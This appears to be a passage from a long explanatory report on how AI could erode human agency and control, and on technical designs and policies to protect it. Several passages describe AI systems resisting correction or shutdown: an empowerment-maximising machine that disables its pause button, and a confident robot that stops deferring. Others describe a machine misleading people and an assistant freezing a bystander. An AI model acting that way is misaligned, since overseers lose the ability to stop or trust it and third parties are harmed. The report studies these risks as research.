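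Boudreaux gave three practical reasons why people might not be able to leave the end state. AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but they depend on motives, skills and money and don't follow from the mathematics. Only the one about handing power back applies directly to a human dictator who needs no AI.

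### Power that does not show up as votes

A decisive coalition is defined by what would follow if its members agreed, which reveals little about how they came to agree. If people hold all five seats, all ten coalitions are human, but those people may lack the skill to question the forecast in front of them. They may have the skill but see only the figures that a system chose for them. Or they may know what is wrong and keep quiet because the minister has threatened to close their department.

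A simple count of decisions also gives each one the same weight. If people keep control of 99 decisions about office furniture but lose control of the one about the budget, they still make 99% of the decisions, even though they have lost most of their power.

Some people with real influence may not be on any committee, like the Soviet commanders whose refusal helped defeat the 1991 coup. Workers who can strike have similar influence. One could count the soldiers or the strikers as a coalition that can block a decision, but it is hard to know in advance how many refusals would be enough. The metrics are therefore easier to apply to a board or a parliament, where the rules are written down, than to a whole society.

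### Deciding is not the same as getting results

Another approach, from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise does not give anyone control over the sunrise. Winning a lottery by chance is not control either, because the winner could not do it reliably.

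Control in this sense requires four things. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or stop making sense. Control also needs a working loop, in which people or machines sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and sense the results. The capacity to respond must match the disturbances, a principle the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety in 1956. Finally, the parts of an organisation must pursue compatible goals.

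Chin and colleagues use a thermostat to explain requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard cannot keep an office at 20°C, even if the thermostat always controls it correctly. A powerful heater cannot do so either if the thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, since somebody may have set a powerful heater never to run at full strength. Similarly, an official may have the legal power to reject an AI system's advice but not use it because they have no time to read the advice.

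Their account covers losses that the coalition metrics would miss. AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, while courts still have to spend time and money checking it. If a court can check 50 exhibits a week and receives 500, nine out of ten go unchecked, even if every judge is human. People then lose control without any AI system gaining it. A large open archive of research papers responded to a flood of low-quality submissions in part by accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science only after they have passed peer review.

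A more serious case comes from the Netherlands, where the authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag welfare applicants as high-risk, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues presume the system was picking out features related to nationality and income patterns, whereas the authorities wanted to find fraud. They treat the affair as a conflict between the goals of an organisation and those of one of its parts, which counting the officials in charge would not have exposed.

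The definition also allows people to stay in control while machines do a great deal. A shepherd whose dog herds the sheep still gets the flock where he wants it. Similarly, a town could count as in control if an AI-run water company achieves the aims the town has set, though the RAND metrics might show a decline in human participation. Someone who values taking part in decisions for its own sake will mind that decline more than someone who mainly wants clean water.

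Chin and colleagues hold that one must always specify who has control and at what level. For example, a company can be fully in control while its customers are not.

The definition lets those who set the goals decide what counts as plausible and reliable, so a group might also appear to keep control by aiming for less. Suppose a council sets ten goals a year and achieves five. If it drops the five it keeps failing at, its success rate rises from 50% to 100%, although it achieves no more than before. The framework lists replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a kind of failure, but to notice this in practice, someone would have to keep a record of what the council used to attempt.

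### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

A single reading of how much control people have says little about whether they can keep it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore use two separate quantities. H_agency(t) stands for people's effective influence at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The other is a probability:

Q_agency = P(no permanent loss of agency | F)

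Here F is a specified hazardous process, such as a government's gradual handover of decisions to AI systems. Q_agency is the chance that people keep or regain their agency, so the chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q_agency.

H_agency and Q_agency describe humanity as a whole, but two imaginary cities show how they differ. The first lets AI systems run traffic, planning and welfare, and its officials rarely interfere, so its H_agency might be 0.3. It has kept trained staff and can cancel its contracts at a month's notice, so its Q_agency might be 0.95. In the second, officials still make most decisions, so its H_agency might be 0.8, but the city has dismissed its planners and can no longer read its own records without the supplier's software, so its Q_agency might be 0.6. The second city has more influence today, but it has a 40% chance of losing that influence permanently, compared with 5%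 for the first.

All these numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer a way to measure them. They describe the scale for H_agency as uncalibrated and leave open how to account for influence that only some people have. Estimates of Q_agency are comparable only if they concern the same process, period and definition of loss. For example, a 5% chance of losing control within ten years could mean a much higher chance within a hundred.

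Even without numbers, the distinction is useful because it implies that nobody can tell from the present situation alone whether a loss is permanent. The same situation might be temporary in one place and irreversible in another. This applies to the RAND end state too. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way back is closed, not just show that people have lacked influence for a long time. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that formal authority could outlast effective influence, which is a good reason to look at how institutions behave as well as at their rules.

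### Four things to track

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggested watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. He cared more about trends than about any single reading, because each decision to delegate may look sensible by itself. He gave no figures for the three indicators, and said he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to assess what new models do to human decision-making. The RAND report adds a fourth indicator, whether an organisation could return to human decision-making if it had to.

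Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose officials reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 2%. They may have caught every mistake if only ten recommendations were wrong, but they missed at least 80 if 100 were wrong. A more informative test would be to mix known errors into copies of old cases and count how many the officials catch. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment was roughly this kind of test, though not with officials doing their own jobs. Claude's users seldom objected to answers that took over their judgement, but they had no official duty to object.

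Whether people have enough time for a decision depends on how long it takes to check the advice. If an independent check takes half an hour and 400 cases arrive each week, checking them all would take 200 hours. Two reviewers working 40 hours each can properly check 160 cases, or 40%. If the number of cases doubles and the staff stays the same, that share falls to 20%, however conscientious the reviewers are. The figure of 20 seconds per target in Gaza comes from one officer's disputed account, so it can't establish a trend.

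The scope of a system's authority includes how many kinds of decisions it makes, how much is at stake, and how many organisations depend on it. Companies sometimes publish part of this information. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Chin and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. This market share does not measure authority, since a company may use a model only to tidy up its emails, but it suggests that many organisations could go wrong at the same time, like the committee with two copies of one model.

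The most direct evidence concerns the ability to restore human work, though much of it, such as the studies of fractions and colonoscopy, is about individuals. Chin and colleagues describe a study by Rani and co-authors (2026) of tools that help people spot misinformation. The tools can help in the short term, but after prolonged use people may become significantly worse at spotting misinformation by themselves. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one AI system to check another.

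The company Klarna cut its workforce and credited AI chatbots for the reduction, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring people again. It could do this partly because there were still people to hire. If every company had replaced its customer-service staff at the same time and stopped training new ones, Klarna might have found nobody to recruit, even if it had the money and the will to reverse course.

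Moon and Boudreaux say that restoring human decision-making would require expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", which presumably includes the meetings and procedures through which people argue and decide. An organisation could test these with a drill. Suppose a benefits office needs 40 trained people to process claims without AI but employs only 12, and training takes 18 months. If the AI system fails, the office can process about 30% of its claims by hand, and it will need 18 months to return to normal even if it finds 28 recruits at once. By repeating the calculation every year, the office might discover the shortage while it still has staff who can teach the work.

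## What can be built into AI systems to protect human choice?

A benefits office can protect itself by keeping enough trained staff to manage without its AI system. Engineers can also try to design the system to leave people with real choices. They could penalize the system for each harm they think of, as with the planner that misled an official, but they may overlook some harms. Several researchers have therefore tried to make people's ability to choose part of the system's goal.

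### Counting options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability in 2005 and called it empowerment. In this technical sense, empowerment is how much a person's actions can affect the states she will later be in, measured in bits. It is a channel capacity, which in communication theory is the most information a line can carry reliably. Here her actions go into the line and the later state of the world comes out:

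Emp(s) = max I(A; S′)

In this formula, s is her present situation, A is her action and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, or how much someone learns about her action by seeing the later state. "Max" means that the formula uses whichever way of choosing actions makes this largest, so it measures what she could bring about, not what she usually does.

Suppose a person stands in a hallway with eight unlocked rooms. Her choice determines which of eight states comes next, so she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If someone locks six of the rooms, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If only one room is left unlocked, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even if that room is pleasant.

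The measure reflects how much control she has over which room she reaches, not how many different rooms she visits. If two rooms are open but a faulty lift takes her to the wrong one 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. If the lift takes her to the wrong one half the time, she has zero bits, even though she still visits both rooms.

Engineers like this measure because they can use it without knowing what she wants. An assistant that unlocks doors raises her empowerment whether she is looking for the kitchen or the library.

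### Training assistants to raise it

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training assistants to increase a person's control, which they call empowerment, instead of guessing her goal, since a wrong guess can make the help useless. Calculating empowerment exactly takes too much computing in realistic settings, so they used a substitute based on how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random. They tested this with people doing a difficult simulated remote-control task and reported success.

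Later researchers often used "effective empowerment", which replaces the best possible way of choosing with the way the person actually behaves. This is easier to compute, but it depends on the person's habits as well as their options. A woman who could enter eight rooms but always goes to the kitchen has 3 bits of empowerment and zero effective empowerment. An assistant could raise her effective empowerment by making her habits more varied, without giving her access to any more rooms.

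*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often produce a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. The researchers reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

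The researchers took programs that another model had written in place of a human and cut each one at a random point. A language model then estimated the probability of the text after each cut. The researchers trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the combined probability is 0.81 after three pieces and 0.16 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

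In a simulation with 554 competition problems, a second model played the programmer. With one small assistant model, this training more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. Eighteen real programmers then tried the trained assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained one. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so they accepted slightly fewer in total, roughly 17 against 21.

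The programmers evidently liked an assistant that interrupted them less. It is less clear whether empowerment had much to do with this, because the human test did not include an equally restrained assistant trained another way. That test also used a much lower threshold, about 0.06, so the assistant would have gone on to write the fourth piece in the example.

Engineers can also measure an AI system's own empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this to estimate how capable AI agents are. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general.

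### Options nobody wants

Having more options doesn't necessarily give a person better choices. Suppose a hospital patient might want heat, light, food or a nurse. One control panel has four buttons that reliably bring these four things, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. Another panel only sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours, but this gives her 10 bits, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment would install the lamp panel.

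*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this can happen, and that the gap can be as large as you like. The paper also examines how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens to her. This measure would rule out the lamp, but it has its own flaw. Suppose an electrician crosses the wires on the first panel so that every button brings the wrong thing. If the patient doesn't know this, each result still reveals which button she pressed, and so what she wanted. The panel therefore scores 2 bits as before, even though she never gets what she asked for.

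Anyone who can reliably achieve many different goals must have considerable empowerment, but a person can have great empowerment and still be unable to achieve any goal she has. When the three researchers compared the measures in random simulated environments that contained neither of these faults, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### A measure that starts from goals

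Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already proposed a measure that avoids both faults by asking whether people could get what they might want:

Power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the probability that a person would achieve goal g if she tried, and Σ adds up the squares of these probabilities for all the goals she might have. Squaring makes reliable options count for more. If she is certain to reach any of the eight rooms she tries for, the sum is 8 and she has 3 bits, as before. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2, so she has 1 bit, the same as with two certain rooms.

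The probabilities come from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and what they know, so an unlocked room adds little if nobody has told her about it. This gives the measure some chance of detecting agenda control, which a count of unlocked doors would miss.

The proposed machine would try to increase this power for everyone over the long term, without guessing anyone's present goal. It would choose higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one, in case the measure leaves out something important. In a small simulated test, a person stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. But the simulation included only one person and gave the robot hardly anything else to do.

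*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) works out how such a machine would behave in other simple situations. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make worse choices from very long menus. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the machine obeys at once, it does what she meant 90% of the time. If it acts only when she gives the same order twice in a row, that rises to nearly 99%, because it would then go wrong only if she made the same mistake twice. Requiring the order a third time would add too little to justify the delay.

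The results are less reassuring when someone wants to switch the machine off. The machine would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If its help made a big enough difference, it might disable the pause button too. It would therefore be hardest to stop where people depended on it most, as in a benefits office with too few trained staff. Heitzig and Potham suggest designing it to assume that it may break down or turn harmful, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

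They also acknowledge that the machine might mislead people about one another's behaviour if this helped them achieve more goals. They are unsure whether this would be undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased people's total power. By the definition of agency used here, misleading people reduces their agency, because people who act on false beliefs have less control over the results of their actions.

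Someone also has to decide which goals to count. If the list has one entry for "drink tea" and fifty for different brands of coffee, a machine that supplies coffee scores far better than one that supplies tea. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions applies here too, because the result depends on how finely someone has divided the possibilities.

### When helping one person weakens another

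A machine that empowers its user may reduce other people's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on a grid of 25 squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square, and boxes blocked some of the paths. The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's effective empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it, but neither kind took the bystander into account. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

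| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it raised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% of layouts |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bottom row shows how much an assistant's goal matters once it has enough ability. Yang and colleagues suggest the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because her movements interfered with the user's progress. The other kind of assistant assumed the bystander would keep wandering when it estimated the user's future options, so it had less reason to stop her. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's target, or left her trapped in a corner because freeing her did not help the user.

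These percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The simulated bystanders also never adapted to the assistant, but a real person might complain or resist.

The researchers then tried an assistant that raised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer targets, so someone has to decide how much each person's influence counts.

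Heitzig and Potham propose giving the most weight to whoever has the least power. In the simplest version of their formula, a person with no choice adds 1 to a total that the machine tries to keep low, a person with two guaranteed options adds 1/2, and a person with four adds 1/4. Suppose two people have two options each, for a total of 1. If the machine leaves one of them with no choice, that person alone adds 1, so the total rises above 1 however many options the other person gets. The machine therefore has no reason to take that choice away.

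This protection weakens as more people benefit. Three people with two options each give a total of 1.5. If one loses her last choice, leaving her a single option, and the other two get eight options each, the total falls to 1.25, which the machine would treat as an improvement. Designers can strengthen the protection by raising a parameter, which is 1 in this example. By Heitzig and Potham's theorem, it would have to be about 20 to protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others.

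### A machine that is unsure what people want

Other researchers want the machine to learn people's goals and stay uncertain about them. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors introduced in 2016, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. Its uncertainty about the goal can give it a reason to accept correction.

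Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down a hedge. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants the hedge gone, in which case cutting it is worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she wants to keep it, in which case cutting it is worth −10. Cutting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and leaving the hedge alone is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and lets her switch it off, it cuts the hedge only when she wants that, so the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her switch it off, even though nobody programmed it to obey her.

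This depends on the owner making good decisions. Let p be the probability that she wants the hedge gone, and e the probability that she makes the wrong call. Announcing the plan is then worth 10(p − e) and cutting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), so announcing is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability that cutting would be a mistake. The robot therefore has a reason to accept correction only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

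The argument can therefore fail in several ways:

- The robot becomes nearly certain. If p is 0.97 and the owner makes mistakes 5% of the time, it cuts the hedge without waiting.
- Its certainty is unjustified. If the designers never included the possibility that she is keeping the hedge for nesting birds, more observation may make the robot more confident in a wrong answer.
- Waiting is expensive. If the delay costs 5, announcing the plan is worth only 1 in the original example, less than cutting at once.
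- There may be no fixed goal to learn. Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games need a true goal that the machine can identify, whereas people's goals change and their behaviour may fit several different ones.

A neighbour who likes the hedge also has no say unless the owner cares what he thinks. The assistant that froze bystanders treated them the same way in a simpler version of this game.

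Developers could combine the machine's uncertainty with a firm rule that people can always switch it off. The rule would cover cases in which the machine is confidently wrong, and the uncertainty would give the machine less reason to try to get around the rule.

### Testing assistants for six behaviours

Most AI assistants in use today have neither of these goals, but researchers can still check whether the assistants behave in ways that support agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six such behaviours.

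| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd but harmless value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who wants the model to make it | 39.2% |
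| Encourage learning | Helping a student to think without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, for example, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

A language model wrote the 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scores each answer, starting at 10 points and deducting some for each fault. In one test, a student asked for help with a statistics problem but did not want a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway. It lost 7 points for giving the solution, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no next step, so it scored 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment and scored 10.

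No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on clarifying questions, while the newest reached 62 to 81%. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored 89 to 94% and their Claude 4 successors 12 to 24%.

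The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. Scores changed sharply between generations, so these results are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

The tests also depend on contested judgements about what agency requires. An experienced user may find clarifying questions annoying, and some people may sincerely want an AI companion. The researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. The automatic scores are therefore at least as consistent as one person's opinion, but people disagree widely about what they are rating.

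Each test is also a single message, so it can't show whether someone comes to depend on an assistant over months. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores. Training on users' ratings is unlikely to produce these behaviours either, since Claude's users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which it might have taken over their judgement.

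### Opening doors or choosing the room

An assistant can widen a person's options or decide for them, and it is not always easy to tell which it is doing. Suppose a man asks for help finding a flat. One assistant finds six he can afford, explains the differences, and negotiates a week for him to think. Another picks a flat and signs the lease. If he only wants somewhere to sleep near work, the second assistant may serve him better.

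The auditor's test for collective decisions also applies here: would the result have been different if the renter had wanted something else? The first assistant passes if the six flats suit different wishes. It fails if all six belong to the same landlord and it left out flats from other landlords. The second passes if it asked the renter beforehand what he cared about, or if he can cancel the lease cheaply.

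The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained completes only what the programmer would probably have typed anyway and leaves the rest to her. This works well for routine code, but a predictable decision can still be important. If a woman has renewed the same insurance policy for ten years, her next renewal is easy to predict. But an assistant that renewed it for her would remove her yearly chance to notice that the policy no longer covers her house. Such an assistant would need to estimate how much is at stake and how easily she could reverse the decision, as well as what she is likely to do.

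### When everyone has a delegate

AI assistants increasingly act as delegates for their users in dealings with other people and machines. A delegate might book a table, haggle over a price or negotiate a lease. Even loyal delegates can leave all their users worse off, like the advisers that told 100 shopkeepers to replace their staff.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing booking systems make phantom reservations to keep their users' options open, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system achieves its own objective, yet hundreds of people cannot get a meal while restaurants that are officially full have empty tables.

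Suppose a smaller town has 100 couples who want to eat out and 120 tables. If each couple's delegate books one table, every couple can eat out. But a delegate that holds two tables until the last minute lets its couple choose between them, which adds one bit of empowerment. If all the delegates do this, the first 60 couples take all 120 tables. The other 40 couples get no table, even though 60 tables end up empty because the delegates cancel too late.

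The San Francisco story is invented, but Trivedi and colleagues also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above competitive levels without communicating with one another. They argue that developers usually train and test AI systems in a world that doesn't react, but people, companies and other machines adapt once a system is in use. They therefore want developers to test systems against opponents that adapt. Such tests might reveal the double bookings, but the delegates would still need a rule they all followed.

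Delegates can also reduce their own users' agency. Bargaining usually means giving up one thing to get another, so a delegate has to decide what its absent user cares about. Suppose a landlord's delegate offers a flat for £950 a month on a fixed three-year lease, or for £1,000 with a month's notice. If the tenant has asked for the lowest rent, his delegate takes the first offer. It has done what he asked, but he can't move to another city for a better job until the lease ends.

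Catalin Mitelut and co-authors made a general argument of this kind in 2023. They held that aligning AI systems with what people intend is not enough, because the systems can also change those intentions, and that designers should treat preserving long-term human agency as a separate requirement. For example, after a few years of good deals, the tenant may stop saying what he wants and ask his delegate to handle everything. The tenant would then have far fewer intentions of his own, even though the delegate would still be aligned with them.

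Protecting a tenant's agency may mean going against his wishes. If his AI delegate turned down a cheaper lease because it would make it harder for him to move, the delegate would be making a decision he never asked it to make. It could instead explain the trade-off and let him choose, but while it waited for his answer, the landlord's delegate might let the flat to someone whose delegate accepted without asking.

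## What rules and institutions could keep people in charge?

A law could require every AI delegate to ask its user before signing, which would protect a tenant who wants to approve his own lease. Rules can protect choices that would put people at too great a disadvantage if they made them alone, but somebody has to enforce those rules, and anyone who breaks one gains an advantage over everyone who follows it.

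The main proposals are at very different stages.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of high-risk AI | EU law, but the duties apply only from December 2027 | People's role in individual decisions |
| Limits on fully automated decisions | Law in the EU and, for firing, in California | People's role in individual decisions |
| Minimum human participation, agency evaluations | On paper | People's role in collective decisions |
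| Reversibility checks | On paper | The ability to take back control |
| Deliberate friction | Voluntary practice | Judgement and skill |
| Limits on AI owning assets | Partly law in some American states | Human ownership |
| Taxes on AI revenue, shared ownership of AI | On paper, though Alaska shares its oil wealth | People's income |
| Faster, more representative democracy | On trial in several countries | Voters' influence |

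### A person who can overrule the machine

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include many that help choose employees, assess borrowers or assist the police. Under the Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, an overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

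These duties make it harder for institutions to leave people out of decisions. They do less to limit agenda control, as in the earlier hiring example.

Human oversight is expensive mainly because it takes staff time. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 250 hours, or about six full-time employees. If the reviewers spend 30 seconds on each and click "confirm", they need little more than eight hours. This worse review saves the bank about 240 hours a week, and the bank could still call it human oversight.

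*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to tell oversight that works from oversight that exists only on paper. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but to learn whether anyone would press it in time, she would have to plant errors and watch what the overseers do. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one specialist complained that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once a human is looking at it.

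The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, it is 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The same amendment also added new bans. One of them, on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

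Regulators could hardly enforce standards that did not exist yet. But during the extra 16 months, a bank may dismiss the loan officers who could have done the careful reviews, and would then have to hire and train new ones to comply.

### When no person decides at all

A stricter approach is to forbid machines to make decisions by themselves. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as when they explicitly consent. California's law of September 2026 against AI-only firing applies the same idea.

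Such a law guarantees a worker that some person is responsible for firing her, and that person might listen to her or refuse to go along with the machine. It takes up a manager's time and slows the employer's decision. The obvious way around it is to have a manager sign whatever list the software produces, since the decision is then no longer fully automated.

Lawmakers and judges have tried to close this gap. An earlier Californian bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers who relied mainly on software to appoint a human reviewer to gather other relevant information. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under that reading, the law may still apply to a company that has a person sign off at the end.

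Rules against AI-only firing also don't prevent the larger economic change, because a human manager may still decide, after careful thought, to replace a whole department with software.

### Minimum numbers of people

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum number of humans in groups that decide high-stakes matters, such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The right number depends on the rule's purpose. On the five-member committee described earlier, two AI members could not win without a human vote. If people should be able to win without AI votes even when one person dissents, only one seat can go to an AI system.

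A threshold would slow decisions, and in some places it could not apply to every decision. Software that balances an electricity grid has to react in fractions of a second, so people would have to approve its rules rather than each action. An organisation could evade the threshold by reclassifying important choices as technical settings that never reach the committee. It could also keep the required people on the committee but give them no time to disagree.

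Moon and Boudreaux also propose agency evaluations, which would measure whether an AI model reduces the number of people in decision-making groups, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see. Existing evaluations assess models' capabilities, safety and alignment, but not how models change human decision-making. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of decision-making groups as one more measurable part of AI risk.

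An evaluation of this kind could reveal agenda control, which a rule about seats would miss. However, the same model may help one council reason through decisions but leave another relying on its answers, so a test before release can't show how it will affect people everywhere. A developer could also choose test conditions that make its product look better than it is. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend tracking decision-making groups after release as well.

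Reversibility checks, such as the benefits office's drill, protect the ability to take back control. Passing them is expensive. The office would have to pay 28 more trained people, and the spending would look wasteful until they were needed. If managers know the date of the drill, they can borrow staff to pass it and send them back afterwards.

### Making people stop and think

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, recommends "strategic friction". Technology companies usually try to remove every delay from their products. Mitchell wants these companies and the organisations that use their products to keep people involved at steps chosen in advance, so that people notice important problems and keep practising their skills.

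Boudreaux does something similar in his own work. He told RAND that he sets out his ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him. An employer could make this habit part of a job. Suppose an official handles 120 cases a day and takes four minutes to write down her own view before she sees the machine's answer. Doing this for every case would fill an eight-hour day. Doing it for one case in ten, chosen at random, would take 48 minutes and would also show how often her view differs from the machine's answer.

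She could get around the requirement by typing a few meaningless words, or by entering another AI system's opinion as her own. Her employer may not object if that clears the queue faster. And if one company's assistant makes its users stop and think, they may switch to one that doesn't.

A theoretical model by researchers at MIT suggests why individuals might choose too little friction. People who learn something for their own purposes also add to the general knowledge that everybody draws on. If AI agents give them good answers, they have less reason to learn, and this shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off on balance, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and the loss of knowledge can reach a tipping point. Nobody has observed such a collapse of knowledge. If the mechanism is real, though, leaving friction to personal choice would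 not be enough, because each user who avoids the effort saves time while most of the harm falls on others.

### Who may own the machines, and who shares the income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and their participation in markets. This would stop machines from building up their own wealth and outbidding people for land or energy. Some American states have taken a step in this direction. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

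A ban on AI systems owning property would have few drawbacks today, since few people want their software to own property. The drawbacks may grow if AI agents that can hold money and sign contracts become much more useful than those that can't. People could also easily get around the ban by having a company own the assets. A human could own the company on paper while an AI system makes every decision. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may even allow a software-controlled company with no human members. A limit on ownership would therefore also need a rule about control.

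Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue at rates that rise with the amount, and using the money to support people's incomes and keep people in important kinds of work. Such a tax can prevent absolute disempowerment by paying for food and rent, but it leaves people dependent on the government that collects it, as oil revenue does.

The tax would be hard to define. If a hospital uses AI to read scans and doctors to explain them, somebody has to decide how much of the bill is AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, which would be a start. Companies could also avoid the tax by shifting profits abroad or splitting up. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first $100 million and 30% above that. A company with $1 billion in AI revenue would owe $280 million, but ten companies with $100 million each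 would owe $100 million in total.

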